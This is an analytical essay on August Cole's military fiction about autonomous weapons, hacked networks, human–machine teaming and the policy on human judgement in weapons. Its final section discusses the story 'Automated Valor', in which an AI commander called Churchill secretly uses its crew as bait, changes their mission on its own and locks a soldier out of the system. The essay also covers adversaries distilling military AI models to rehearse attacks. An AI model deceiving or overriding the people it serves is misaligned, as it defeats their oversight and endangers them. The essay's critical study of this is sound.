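# August Cole on autonomous weapons, human–machine teaming and trust in military AI

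## August Cole and his use of fiction to study war

August Cole is an American writer who uses fiction to study how artificial intelligence and autonomous machines may change war. He works most often with Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America. They wrote the novels *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a war between the United States and China, and *Burn-In* (2020), about an FBI agent who has to work with a robot. Cole has also published short stories and essays and co-authored a paper on AI in military planning. Most of this work deals with how much control people keep over machines that can find and attack targets, when soldiers should trust such machines, how easily an enemy can break or fool them, and what happens when combat moves faster than people can think.

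Cole came to the subject as a reporter covering the defence industry for *The Wall Street Journal*. According to the biography published by his company, Useful Fiction, he helped to break the story while there of foreign spies hacking into the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 stealth jet. From 2014 through 2017 he directed a project at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that drew on creative work for insight into future conflict and was known as both Art of Future Warfare and Art of the Future. He and Singer founded Useful Fiction and are its managing partners. Cole is also an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London.

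From 2020 to 2023, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) ran *Warring with Machines*, a project on the ethics of military AI whose page lists Cole as an external member. Gregory Reichberg and the team he led focused on the people who serve alongside AI-enabled machines, and on how to keep human responsibility clear as machines take over human tasks. They studied physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning, all of which Cole has written about.

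### Making a useful-fiction story

Singer and Cole call their method "useful fiction" or "fictional intelligence" (FICINT, modelled on military abbreviations such as HUMINT, for human intelligence). Both terms refer to stories that are based on documented research and intended to inform decisions. The method began with their novel *Ghost Fleet*. Singer and Cole (2025) recalled in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* that when they started the novel in 2012, most American planners expected more counter-terrorism and counter-insurgency, and gave little thought to cyber weapons, fragile supply chains or increasingly autonomous drones. They thought a novel would work better than non-fiction to make readers take a war between great powers seriously.

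The work now usually begins with a client and a question. Useful Fiction promises that "customer goals, experiences, and audiences determine the best narrative". One example is *Stories From Tomorrow* (2023), a useful-fiction collection from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British government's military research body. Dstl wanted to explain and explore technologies that might transform war, such as quantum computing. The writers then draw on technical work and interview specialists, and they try to stay within what Dstl calls the "rules of the real".

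This kind of fiction also needs a plausible scenario. In the opening story, "A glimmer of hope", a historian in 2039 interviews Ellen Tsai, a retired Royal Marine, about a rout of British forces. The enemy has used quantum technology to break the forces' encryption. The marines' own drone flies into their own robot, and an officer has to run from trench to trench telling people to go silent, because the enemy has got into the network he would normally use to give the order. The retreat to the boats deliberately echoes Dunkirk, because Dstl thinks a familiar event helps readers to grasp an unfamiliar technology.

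The plot then has to force a character to make a decision. Tsai ends up in a life raft while an enemy robot submarine searches the water around her in a box pattern. It ignores the raft, apparently because its software looks for warships. Another marine, Laine Fields, whose father taught him to fish with explosives, throws a grenade at it, and Tsai swims down and prises open the hatch. The submarine was not designed for such an attack, and the scene is about *brittleness*, a system's tendency to fail abruptly when conditions differ from those it was built for, or when an enemy interferes.

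Finally, the writers show readers some of the factual basis for the story. Dstl put a factual note on quantum technology before Tsai's interview. Singer and Cole's novels have endnotes, so readers can look up where a particular device came from.

### Why stories persuade, and whom they reach

Dstl argues that stories can hold a reader's attention where white papers often fail. Following a character through an event gives readers a context for new information. Showing the event from the other side, or a good plan running into a complication, also works as a kind of "red teaming", the military practice of having someone play the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Sympathy for a character involves readers emotionally, which Dstl believes makes them more likely to act. People also share stories more readily than slides.

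Most of this is plausible, but Dstl cites no experiments to support it. Its account of how feeling leads to action relies on the popular notion that stories engage the left and right sides of the brain, which is poor neuroscience. A more serious problem is that a story that got the technology wrong could produce all of these effects just as well.

Singer and Cole have found buyers for the method. They say they have worked with more than 60 partners, including every US military service, partners in NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Fortune 100 companies. For the US Army they wrote a book-length story, *Task Force Talon*, which conveys lessons from the Army's field manual on operations through the eyes of a young officer at the front. They also say the method helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments" that would not otherwise have been approved. They did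 not name the investments, so outsiders cannot check how much the stories contributed.

In February 2026 the national security news site Defense One (2026) announced that the pair would write a monthly column of short fiction. In the announcement Singer described the stories as "not predictions, but tools for better thinking about today and tomorrow". Dstl also warns that its stories are not predictions and do not even reflect the most likely future.

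Singer and Cole nevertheless keep track of "Ghost Fleet moments", real events that resemble something in the novel, such as closer military ties between China and Russia. When an interviewer asked which of the novel's forecasts had not developed as expected, they did not name a miss and instead described a theme they had lacked room for, information warfare inside America. A list of hits that leaves out the misses is not evidence of foresight, and the hits should not count for much anyway if the stories are not predictions.

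### Objections to the method

A fiction writer controls what the characters do and how the story ends, whereas in a war game, where players act out a conflict under rules, a human opponent can do something the designer did not expect. In "A glimmer of hope" the enemy's quantum machines beat almost every digital system they meet because the premise gives them that power, and the story changes the physics to allow it. Tsai, a marine, explains over a beer that quantum technology let the enemy's data exist in many places around the world at once, so the submarines had whatever information the drones had gathered. In reality, entangled particles cannot, by themselves, carry a message from one place to another. Tsai may have garbled the explanation, but the historian does not question it, and Dstl tells readers that research informs even the dialogue. Readers cannot easily tell which lines are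 based on research and which were written to serve the plot.

Endnotes help with part of this, because readers can use them to trace a device to its origin. But they don't show whether the events that connect one device to the next are plausible, and those events make up most of a war story's argument.

The vividness of the stories is a separate problem, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. A gripping account of a drone swarm can raise a reader's estimate of the danger without adding any evidence. Singer's reply that the stories are tools for thinking is fair but limited. A story can show that a failure is conceivable and reveal an assumption that planners did not know they were making. Planners still need trials, exercises and the record of actual wars to find out how likely the failure is.

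Military clients pay for much of this work, and a novel written to teach the Army's manual is unlikely to show that the manual is wrong. The stories don't simply flatter their clients, since British forces collapse in Dstl's opening story and the war in *Ghost Fleet* goes badly for the United States. But a client may have a use for a story about its own defeat. Dstl, itself a research laboratory, draws the moral that the most crucial period often comes well before the war, and its example is Britain's pre-war investment in the radar network that helped to win the Battle of Britain. The moral may well be right, but readers of any such story should ask what spending the defeat is meant to justify.

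Singer and Cole have answered two critics, whom they did not name. A Chinese officer, reviewing *Ghost Fleet* for a military college, wrote that they were trying to justify an American build-up in order to start a war with China. They replied that the imagined war neither starts nor ends well for the United States. This answers the charge of wanting a war better than the charge of wanting a build-up, since a novel about a disastrous war can make a strong case for more ships. An American military professor took them for techno-optimists who think that technology decides wars and the human side hardly matters. They replied more convincingly, in an interview, that they had tried to show the opposite. In the same interview they compared today's AI enthusiasts with the theorists of the 1990s who promised that technology would solve the old problems of combat.

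Bächle and Bareis (2025) make a broader criticism in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a collection of academic essays. They observe that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapons", and that people fill the gap with images from science fiction, national policy and ethical debate. These images then influence investment, policy and the design of real equipment. Armed forces deliberately use this influence when they bring invented futures into their decisions. If Bächle and Bareis are right, useful fiction describes autonomous weapons and also helps determine what officials think they are. Singer and Cole could accept most of this, since they want their stories to drive change, but it makes it more important for the stories to portray the technology accurately.

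### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An *autonomous weapon* can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An example is a drone that circles over a valley, recognises a tank and dives on it without human approval. This follows the Pentagon's definition, under which a homing missile that chases the one tank its gunner selected is only semi-autonomous. *Human–machine teaming* means that people and partly autonomous machines share a task, each doing part of the sensing, deciding or acting. For example, a small robot drives round a corner ahead of a patrol and marks possible gunmen on a screen, and the sergeant decides whether to fire.

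Writers on the subject also describe where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding, deciding on and attacking a target.

- With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. A drone's software marks a truck as a rocket launcher, and the drone holds its fire until an officer agrees to that strike.
- With a human *on the loop*, a person can watch the attack and stop it. A ship's guns fire at incoming missiles on their own while a sailor follows the screen, ready to halt them.
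- With the human *out of the loop*, nobody has a part in the attack once the system is running. A drone loses its radio link, carries on, and finds and hits a tank that no person has looked at.

A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous by this definition, because it can attack without further action from anyone.

Most drone strikes in Ukraine still have people in the loop. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande put the crew for a single first-person-view drone at three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. They explain that armies want to change this because the drone needs a continuous link to its operator, and if jamming or terrain cuts the link, most such drones drift off course or fall. It is harder to say how far the change has gone, because Bondar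 and Mande write at one point that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

This kind of slippage is common. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement around the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. Bondar and Mande would widen the term to include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, where, they say, the decision to strike increasingly happens.

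### US policy on autonomy in weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which governs autonomy in American weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. It also requires rigorous and realistic testing. The news site DefenseScoop reported that autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, also need approval from senior officials before formal development. The Pentagon can waive the directive, but it must report waivers to the defence committees in Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and as of late 2026 it is unconfirmed whether a new text is in force.

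The 2023 wording of the Pentagon's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had never made clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is, or who determines it. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, worried in a letter to the defence secretary that a hurried rewrite of the directive could compress testing and leave commanders less room for judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished work on a draft defence bill two days before the letter's date, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would write the human-judgement requirement into law. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive.

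## Ghost Fleet and later stories on networks that can be hacked

In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), American forces lose the opening battles of a war because an enemy has got into their shared parts, satellites and computer networks. A group of Chinese business and military leaders called the Directorate has replaced the Communist Party. It attacks the United States with Russian help, destroys most of the Pacific Fleet and occupies Hawaii. The Americans eventually retake the islands with help from ships in the Navy's reserve, the "ghost fleet" of the title.

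### How the Americans lose

The defeat starts in the supply chain, because some of the Chinese microchips in the F-35 and other American weapons carry hidden malicious code. Chinese hackers also get a virus into the computers of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's spy service, and launch a much larger cyber attack from there.

The fighting opens in space, where Chinese weapons knock out GPS and several satellites that American forces use for communications and imagery. Cyber attacks hit *command and control*, the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Singer and Cole recalled a scene in which a security guard at a port films the first attack on his phone, and his followers learn that the country is at war while its leaders in Washington still don't know. The F-35s then fail because of their chips, and a Marine pilot dies in one.

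The Chinese can also track nuclear submarines, which should have survived because they spend most of their time hidden and out of contact. The tracking relies on Cherenkov radiation, the faint light that appears when particles from a reactor move through water faster than light does. Even a perfectly secure network would not have saved the submarines, because this method involves no hacking. *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, in New Lines Magazine, sums up the outcome as "a crippled U.S. military".

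Older ships and aircraft still work because they predate the infected chips and their crews can fight without the satellites. Poland secretly lends the US Navy diesel submarines, which have no reactor for the enemy to detect. The US government also collects old microchips to replace the infected ones.

The novel has nearly 400 endnotes. Ten years after publication, Cole said on the podcast Building the Base that he and Singer included them partly to show that nothing in the book was classified. The notes support the devices individually, but the plot depends on all the attacks working on the same day. If the chips, the virus, the anti-satellite weapons and the submarine tracker each had an independent 70 per cent chance of working, the chance of all four working would be about 24 per cent.

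Cole's own reporting on the F-35 has a similar limit. Spies broke into the programme, but stealing information about an aircraft is much easier than making it fail in combat.

### Why connected forces can fail together

Connecting forces makes them stronger, because a ship can fire at something that only a distant drone can see. But if an enemy corrupts what the ship and the drone share, both can fail at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

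Suppliers' faults can be independent or shared. If ten aircraft use chips from ten separate suppliers, and each chip independently has a one-in-ten chance of a fatal fault, one aircraft fails on average and the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same chip design, with the same chance of a fatal fault, the average loss is still one aircraft, but the chance of losing all ten rises to one in ten. A planner who looked only at average reliability would miss this difference.

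In this example, the novel combines two problems that need different solutions. An F-35 with its radio switched off still has the bad chip, so disconnecting it from the network may not help, but buying chips from several trusted makers would. The virus in the military's computers is a network problem, so being able to disconnect and keep operating helps.

The war in Ukraine is a partial test of this argument. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. The modems failed together, much as equipment does in *Ghost Fleet*. But the Ukrainians had other ways to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. They later came to depend heavily on Starlink, the satellite service of one American company, which solved the immediate problem but left them dependent on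 another shared network. Singer and Cole therefore seem right that shared systems can fail all at once, but it is much less certain that such a failure would lose a campaign.

American dependence on satellites remains a serious weakness. Novelly (2026) reported in *Space war looms* that the United States was unprepared for the fallout of a war in space, which would cripple the global economy and hinder some of the military's key missions. The effects on the military in *Ghost Fleet* are much more severe.

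Military systems can also share an AI model. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can harvest the logic of the publicly released models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into the systems themselves. "Distilling" a model means training a copy on its answers. An enemy with a good copy could also practise attacks on it in private, and an attack that worked might then work against every military tool built on the same original, without anyone having planted a chip.

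### Whether old equipment is a remedy

An old ship is protected from some attacks, but it has weaker sensors and slower communications. It also needs sailors who remember how to run it, and in *Ghost Fleet* retired veterans come back to help. If the enemy still has working satellites, the old ship is easy to find, and its crew can't see who is about to shoot at it.

Singer and Cole give the old ships modern support. A billionaire's private soldiers seize the Chinese space station, ending the threat to American satellites, and the hacker group Anonymous cripples the Directorate's cyber forces. The USS *Zumwalt*, a modern destroyer with a railgun, which fires shells with electromagnetic force instead of explosives, leads the fleet back to Hawaii. The old equipment gives the Americans time, and they win after attacking China's space and cyber forces roughly as China had attacked theirs.

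The fall of France in 1940 is also evidence against disconnecting. Cole told Building the Base about a project for the French defence ministry based on *Strange Defeat*, the historian Marc Bloch's account of the defeat. He said French leaders had built their defences and expected to win, and then met an enemy who had combined new technologies such as radio and aircraft. That is a good warning against complacency. But the Germans had the advantage because they connected their forces better, so an army that gave up its networks for fear of hackers might repeat the French mistake.

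A more practical remedy is to use chips from different makers, have several ways to communicate and navigate, and have crews regularly practise with the network switched off. A reserve of old ships also provides some variety, but it is probably not the cheapest way to get it.

### What reviewers accepted and doubted

Military reviewers tended to accept the novel's account of American weaknesses but doubt the plausibility of its war. Reviewing *Ghost Fleet* in the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Ziarnick gave a "qualified 'yes'" when considering whether the book teaches readers about modern warfare. Ziarnick found it very strong on America's poor defences in space and on the complacent belief that it doesn't matter whether the country makes computer chips or potato chips. But China's reasons for fighting seemed mechanical to Ziarnick, and China's chief strategist follows Japan's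 Second World War strategy almost exactly.

A second reviewer for the journal, Garretson, was warmer and called the novel "a wonderful inoculation against surprise". Garretson also noted that air, space and cyber power are slow to build and "lightning fast in effect". That is why the infected chips do so much damage. They can fail in seconds, but a country that discovers them after war begins may need months or years to replace them.

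A reviewer for the CIA's in-house journal thought the insecure electronics supply chain alone gave intelligence officers plenty to think about, but wanted a backstory explaining how relations between the United States, China and Russia had got so bad. The reviewer also liked the role of human spies. The Americans get their first clue to how China tracks their submarines from a Russian general at an embassy party, who hides it in a remark about Chekov, the navigator in *Star Trek*.

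The missing politics matters to the argument about networks. Farley (2015) objected that Singer and Cole rush past the origins of the war in *Ghost Fleet*, although a country's reasons for fighting affect its military objectives and how far it will escalate. An attack that blinds American satellites and exposes American nuclear submarines could look like the start of a nuclear strike. A Chinese government with limited aims might well hold back from such an attack, even if its hackers could carry it out.

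Jacobsen, an Air Force colonel, made a related complaint in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), while crediting *Ghost Fleet* with popularising the idea that a war with China was possible. The risk of nuclear escalation is nearly absent from the novel, which, like two later novels about such a war, depends on "cyber magic". With a real cyber weapon, an attacker has to get into a particular system and stay hidden there, perhaps for years, and a routine software update can undo the work without the attacker knowing.

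Eric Murphy, an Air Force strategist, wrote the harshest review. In The Strategy Bridge, he called *Ghost Fleet* disastrous and told readers to try Singer's non-fiction, where they would find nearly every idea in the novel. If he is right, the novel mainly adds the chain of events that connects those ideas.

The book still had a practical use. Cole told Building the Base that Pentagon staff who worried about supply chains could hand it to colleagues and say, "read this book and you'll understand why our hair is on fire". Cole is not a neutral witness, but it is believable that a thriller can help officials who already have the evidence and can't get anyone to read it.

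### Looking back after ten years

In their September 2025 interview, Singer and Cole said that the technologies and weaknesses planners had neglected in 2012 were now mainstream concerns. They also said they had been right about the arrival of an "eccentric space-obsessed billionaire" in American national security, and about the Navy retiring its railgun programme, which they thought it did too early.

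The interviewer asked Singer and Cole whether they had changed their minds about *over-reliance*, which means depending on a machine more than its performance justifies. They said they wished they could be more positive, but "that issue endures". As evidence they cited two Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon, which hid inside American infrastructure such as power and water systems, and Salt Typhoon, which got into telephone companies. The campaigns show that Chinese hackers can get into networks and stay there, but not that they could switch off an American fleet. Singer and Cole also said that the military still thinks of its big older weapons as "apex predators", while enemies have learned to hunt them with drones and new uses of AI and data.

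Singer and Cole likened today's AI enthusiasts to the theorists of the 1990s who believed in a "revolution in military affairs". Those theorists expected sensors, precise weapons and computer networks to let American commanders see almost everything on a battlefield and so lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders make decisions. Singer and Cole think the promise is wrong again, because AI systems have built-in flaws in their data, in the conclusions they draw and in how they share them, and because enemies are working on ways to exploit those flaws.

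The second reason is stronger. AI has improved a lot since the interview, and some of the flaws may shrink. But a better model doesn't help much if the enemy controls what its sensors see, and an enemy has a strong incentive to keep trying. The comparison with the 1990s is a less useful guide to what AI can do, since software then could do very little of what AI does now. Singer and Cole said they are not Luddites and want a balance between new technology and the lessons of past wars.

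### The charge of techno-optimism

When a professor called Singer and Cole techno-optimists, they warned that a "misplaced faith in technology" can lead to disaster when it makes armies ignore the human side of war. On Building the Base, Cole answered a critic who had accused them of being in love with technology: "I don't think you finished the thing". He said that they had given a mothballed railgun a front-line role partly to show how hard such weapons are to build, and that technology is not always the answer.

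But the ending is the best evidence for critics such as Jacobsen, who called the novel "fundamentally a book about gadgets on the battlefield". As Jacobsen pointed out, the railgun turns a key battle, and the story closes with one of its shells hitting a decisive target. It is also hard to use the railgun as a warning about technology while complaining that the Navy gave it up too early. Singer and Cole's reply fits the first half of the book, where the Americans trust their machines and lose, but not the second half, where they win largely with better machines.

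### Hacked networks in the newer stories

In *Task Force Talon*, Singer and Cole's novel for the US Army, the enemy has equipment similar to the Americans'. Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi-domain warfare* (2024) reported that the novel would draw on current conflicts and recent exercises. The story builds up to "multidomain operations", in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace act together. Such operations need good connections, so the Army's own doctrine faces the problem in *Ghost Fleet*, that networks can be hacked.

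Cole returned to *Ghost Fleet* in a 2026 talk, *The Ghost Fleet Redux*. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which recorded the talk, he examined how commercial technology, uncrewed systems and AI had moved from speculative fiction into real warfare. The current use of drones and AI vindicates the novel's interest in them, but it doesn't show how well they will hold up against an enemy who can get into their networks.

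Singer and Cole's monthly stories for Defense One cover different parts of the subject. In *The quantum curtain* (2026), American intelligence loses much of its ability to gather information because nobody can break a new form of encryption. The October story, *Across the line* (2026), is about how infantry, armour and robots might fight together.

*'Mission ahead, heavens above'* (Defense One, 2026), the first of the series, deals most directly with hacking. Singer and Cole wrote it in support of US Special Operations Command. In the story, the Americans hack Chinese systems, as China hacked theirs in *Ghost Fleet*. Colonel Scot Shieh leads a raid on a Chinese satellite ground station in Argentina while other teams attack sites around the world. American hackers break into the air defences, shut down the radars and disguise a transport plane full of soldiers as one carrying Chinese leaders.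 Most of the guards inside the station surrender because they don't want to fight without their robots.

Shortly before the raid, China also hacked a U.S. Marine unit's *machine vision*, the software that identifies objects in images or video. The unit was in Tanzania. Its software mistook an empty civilian bus for a Chinese combat robot, and a drone struck the bus. When Shieh's soldiers launch small attack drones at Chinese mortars, an AI system has already approved the strike, but because of that mistake Shieh wants to check for himself.

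Shieh's check is weaker than it looks, because he opens the camera footage from one of the drones only after the drones and the mortars have vanished from his map. He confirms that the people at the mortars were soldiers, but by then it would have been too late to save them if they hadn't been. The footage also reaches him over the network that he fears the enemy may be faking. While he watches it, he doesn't notice that a team of Navy SEALs is in trouble at a rocket base in French Guiana until a buzz in his helmet alerts him.

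The American network nevertheless keeps working across several continents for the whole raid. Singer and Cole had warned in *Ghost Fleet* against counting on such luck. The story's best argument against over-reliance is a smaller scene outside the control building. Shieh and another officer are staring into their displays as drones search the third floor. Sergeant Major Viola Rodrigo knocks them both to the ground a moment before machine-gun fire hits the wall above their heads.

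## Trusting a machine partner and obeying a machine commander

Colonel Shieh looked at his drone's footage after the strike. A fighter pilot with a robot wingman can't wait that long, because a mistake by the wingman could kill him. Cole described such a pair from *Ghost Fleet* on the podcast of the Modern War Institute at West Point. An F-15 from the "boneyard", where the Air Force stores retired aircraft, fights beside an unmanned flying wing. Cole and Singer wanted to explore whether the pilot could trust the wingman to protect him, or if it might endanger him and get in the way of the mission.

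Cole thinks combat will push armed forces towards such machines even if pilots dislike them. On the same podcast he said that the thinking battle requires, from tactics up to strategy, will "totally outstrip what we're able to do today", so machines will make more of the decisions. But a pilot who has no time to think a fight through also has no time to check what the wingman is doing. He has to decide how far to trust it before he takes off, and he needs some evidence to base that decision on.

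*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes a test pilot's work on the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. A single keystroke turned Search from a pilot into "something like a dog handler". Pilots learn to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, and an older aircraft that loses contact with its pilot follows fixed steps that everyone knows in advance. The new software, however, may do something unexpected but correct. A surprising action might save a pilot's life by distracting an opponent, or might cause a mid-air collision.

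Suppose nine in ten of a wingman's surprising manoeuvres are good. A pilot who cancels every surprise gives up nine good manoeuvres for each bad one prevented. That is still the right policy if the harm from a bad manoeuvre is more than nine times the benefit of a good one, which might be true if the bad manoeuvre causes a collision.

Search wants manuals that help operators make this kind of judgement. They would rate a task's difficulty for the software, put a probability on the risk, and allow for how much attention the pilot can spare. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of manuals for the new aircraft, which Search has reviewed, but pilots still have no guidance on how to tell whether a machine is being clever or malfunctioning. Search's argument is one pilot's view and includes no figures on how often wingmen go wrong, but it shows that the *Ghost Fleet* pilot's dilemma is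 real.

### Testing a robot partner in *Burn-In*

*Burn-In* is about how a person might gather the evidence. It is set in policing rather than war, although its heroine, the FBI agent Lara Keegan, handled robots as a Marine. While she hunts a terrorist through a future Washington, the FBI has her try out a humanoid robot called TAMS (Tactical Autonomous Mobility System). A "burn-in" means running a device continuously to find its defects before anyone depends on it. Ankersen quotes TAMS reciting the definition in *'In a Narrow Alley'*, a review of the novel, and describes how Keegan moves from hostility to resignation and then to appreciation.

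*Super-Robot TAMS Navigates a Marine Corps 'Kill House'* (Singer and Cole, 2021), an excerpt from the novel, describes an early trial in the Kill House, a maze of rooms where the FBI's hostage rescue team practises with live ammunition. Keegan gives the robot, TAMS, a little more to do each time. On the first run, she and her friend Noah Reddy do all the shooting, at mannequins mounted on robot vacuum cleaners, while TAMS follows three metres behind. It jerks its head towards every shot, so she tells it to ignore police gunfire. On the second run, it marks targets on her glasses and puts a blue X over an unarmed one. Then she hands it a pistol with a single round and a device on the muzzle that slows the bullet by nearly 90 per cent, and turns her back. TAMS switches the gun to its left hand in a way that makes her jerk back in surprise, then hits its target.

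During the second run a red sphere appears on Keegan's glasses over a bare wall, marking movement that TAMS has detected in the next room. She first takes it for a glitch. When she realises what it means, she fires three shots through the wall and hits a mannequin, and Reddy whistles in admiration. This fits Search's category of correct but unexpected behaviour, and Singer and Cole present it as a success. But a sensor that works by sound can't easily tell a gunman from a hostage, and the house contains unarmed mannequins to catch careless shooters. Within seconds Keegan has gone from doubting the robot to shooting at something she can't see because the robot marked it. That looks like over-reliance, and in a real rescue it could kill a hostage.

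TAMS's rules forbid it to use lethal weapons, and it needs human authorisation to fire non-lethal ones. Keegan complains that anyone who has to ask first will be too late for "the shot that matters the most". This is a character's opinion, and she has just refused to let TAMS go through the house alone. Her test also shows how loose authorisation can be. She orders TAMS to engage "secondary targets" before either of them has seen the room, and it then fires at a mannequin without asking again. By the Pentagon's definition, TAMS is an autonomous weapon at that moment, even though a person authorised it to fire.

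Repeated trials are a sensible way to build trust, but a handful of them will usually miss rare failures. A robot that makes a mistake in one room out of a hundred has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 rooms without one. Keegan would need about 300 rooms to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mistake. Trials with vacuum cleaners also don't show how the robot would handle an enemy trying to fool its sensors. Reddy suggests a harder test, with wax bullets and his own team as the enemy, but Keegan puts it off.

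### What the robot learns and who controls it

TAMS also changes as it works. In American University's *Book Review*, Reid Barbier describes it as starting close to a blank slate and becoming an effective partner by taking in data from Keegan and the situations they get into. In the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *The Future of Irregular Warfare* (2020), Cole similarly said that Keegan's relationship with the robot changes as it gets access to more data. He thought that stories about machines seldom deal with this. The extra data makes TAMS more useful, but it also makes the robot Keegan relies on late in the novel somewhat different from the one she tested in the Kill House. A burn-in works best on a device that stays the same, so a machine that keeps learning needs new trials when it changes.

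TAMS also depends on a network. In a flood scene that Singer introduced in *The Real Robotic Revolution*, Keegan sends the robot into a flooded Metro station to rescue a trapped woman, and it loses its connection as it goes under. It still brings the woman out, but then has to reboot and go up to the street for a signal. TAMS can therefore finish a simple task alone, but Keegan can't see or correct what it does while it is disconnected.

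When the network is working, other people may be able to access the robot too. Keegan's superiors disagree about whether the trial should succeed, and Casey (2021) notes that government and private industry are more entwined and corrupt than ever in the novel's America. Keegan acts as if she knows this. When she wants to speak frankly to Reddy, she leaves TAMS by the door and walks to the edge of the compound, where an aircraft's engines nearly drown out their voices. As a Marine she learned to "never trust a bot you don't know how to snuff out", and she keeps a multi-tool on her belt. She might be able to disable the robot in front of her with it, but it can't stop somebody else from reading the robot's data or sending it orders.

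Sullivan (2020), a former police officer, points out in *Book Review* that the police depend on the consent of the communities they serve. Keegan's trust in TAMS isn't enough if the public doesn't share it, a complication that an army at war mostly doesn't have.

### Growing fond of a machine

Singer insists that TAMS is a tool, like a car or a toaster, but he told Task & Purpose in *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI* that people can't help treating it as more than that. He mentioned troops in Iraq and Afghanistan who held funerals for destroyed robots, or ran out under machine-gun fire to rescue a vehicle stuck in the mud. Keegan tells herself not to be like them, but after the flood rescue she calls TAMS "hero", a National Guard sergeant salutes it, and a crowd of hundreds applauds.

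Johnson (2024) warns in *Is there a Human in the Machine?* that people who think a machine is more capable than it is may become complacent and leave too much of a shared task to it. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. During the pandemic, people who were lonely, anxious or afraid grew more attached to chatbots. Johnson worries that soldiers might come to think a machine teammate deserves more protection than the human enemy.

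Human-like features can also help pilots tell what a machine is about to do, which makes them work better with it. Much of Johnson's evidence comes from civilian life, so how far it applies to combat is partly a guess. But soldiers are often lonely and afraid, so it would be surprising if none of it applied to them.

### Serving under an AI commander

Cole went much further in "Automated Valor", a short story published in May 2018 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. The British Army had asked him what its operating environment would look like in the 2030s, according to the introduction to an excerpt that the news site Task & Purpose ran as *The Future of Warfighting?* The story is set in Djibouti in April 2039, where British, American and Kenyan forces are fighting Chinese troops and a local militia over a port. An AI called Churchill commands three soldiers who share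 an armoured vehicle. They belong to the British Commonwealth Legion, which recruits foreigners who want British citizenship. Sticky is the gunner, C is the driver, and JoJo, a staff sergeant, handles the vehicle's systems and communications.

Churchill adapts its manner to each of them to get their best performance. Sticky hears the purring voice of Lady Randolph Churchill, Winston's American mother. JoJo hears the ambitious young Winston of the Boer War, and C hears the grand wartime prime minister.

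The soldiers have delegated most of the thinking to Churchill, which decides where the vehicle goes, picks targets, draws up the plan, relays orders from headquarters and raises C's dose of stimulants. It also releases rolling mines without human approval. The soldiers fire many of the other weapons, buy air support on an open market and take over the driving when a rocket damages the vehicle. The vehicle can split in two, and Churchill needs human approval to take the rear half, which carries the main laser, into battle with full autonomy. The crew can also destroy the vehicle if they think the enemy has taken control of Churchill.

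The three soldiers are hiding in an underground car park when a Chinese AI attacks Churchill, their machine commander. JoJo notices a huge spike in Churchill's processing and asks whether it can still fight, but gets no answer. He covers a camera with his boot and draws a finger across his throat, the crew's agreed signal that the enemy has compromised their commander. They are preparing to abandon and destroy the vehicle when Churchill comes back, as steady as ever. JoJo demands proof of its authority, Churchill passes a series of spoken and physical checks, and all three soldiers sigh with relief.

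The checks convince the crew that the enemy hasn't taken over Churchill, but not that Churchill is being open with them. It later admits that it went into the car park expecting the Chinese AI to follow, using the crew as bait without telling them. The attack revealed the location of another Churchill that the Chinese had captured. Churchill has also changed the crew's mission, apparently on its own initiative, since it says headquarters knows about the captured AI and isn't sure how to act. When JoJo tries to work with the American and Kenyan troops the crew was originally supposed to support, Churchill locks him out of the system.

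Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard here. JoJo approves the split based on a plan Churchill wrote, without knowing why they are in the car park. C may not have read the plan, since Sticky still has to ask him whether he reviewed it once the rear half is in action. Churchill's secrecy is also bad tactics. If the crew had known about the trap, they would have had a reason to expect the spike in processing. Instead, they almost destroy their commander while it is carrying out its plan.

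The tailored voices could make over-reliance worse. A human officer who is out of his depth often sounds it, but a voice designed to get good performance out of a soldier may be just as reassuring when the plan is bad. The soldiers also hear three different Churchills, which could make it harder for them to compare their doubts. The voices blur together only when the rocket hits, and the crew learn more about Churchill's condition from that fault than from its usual calm.

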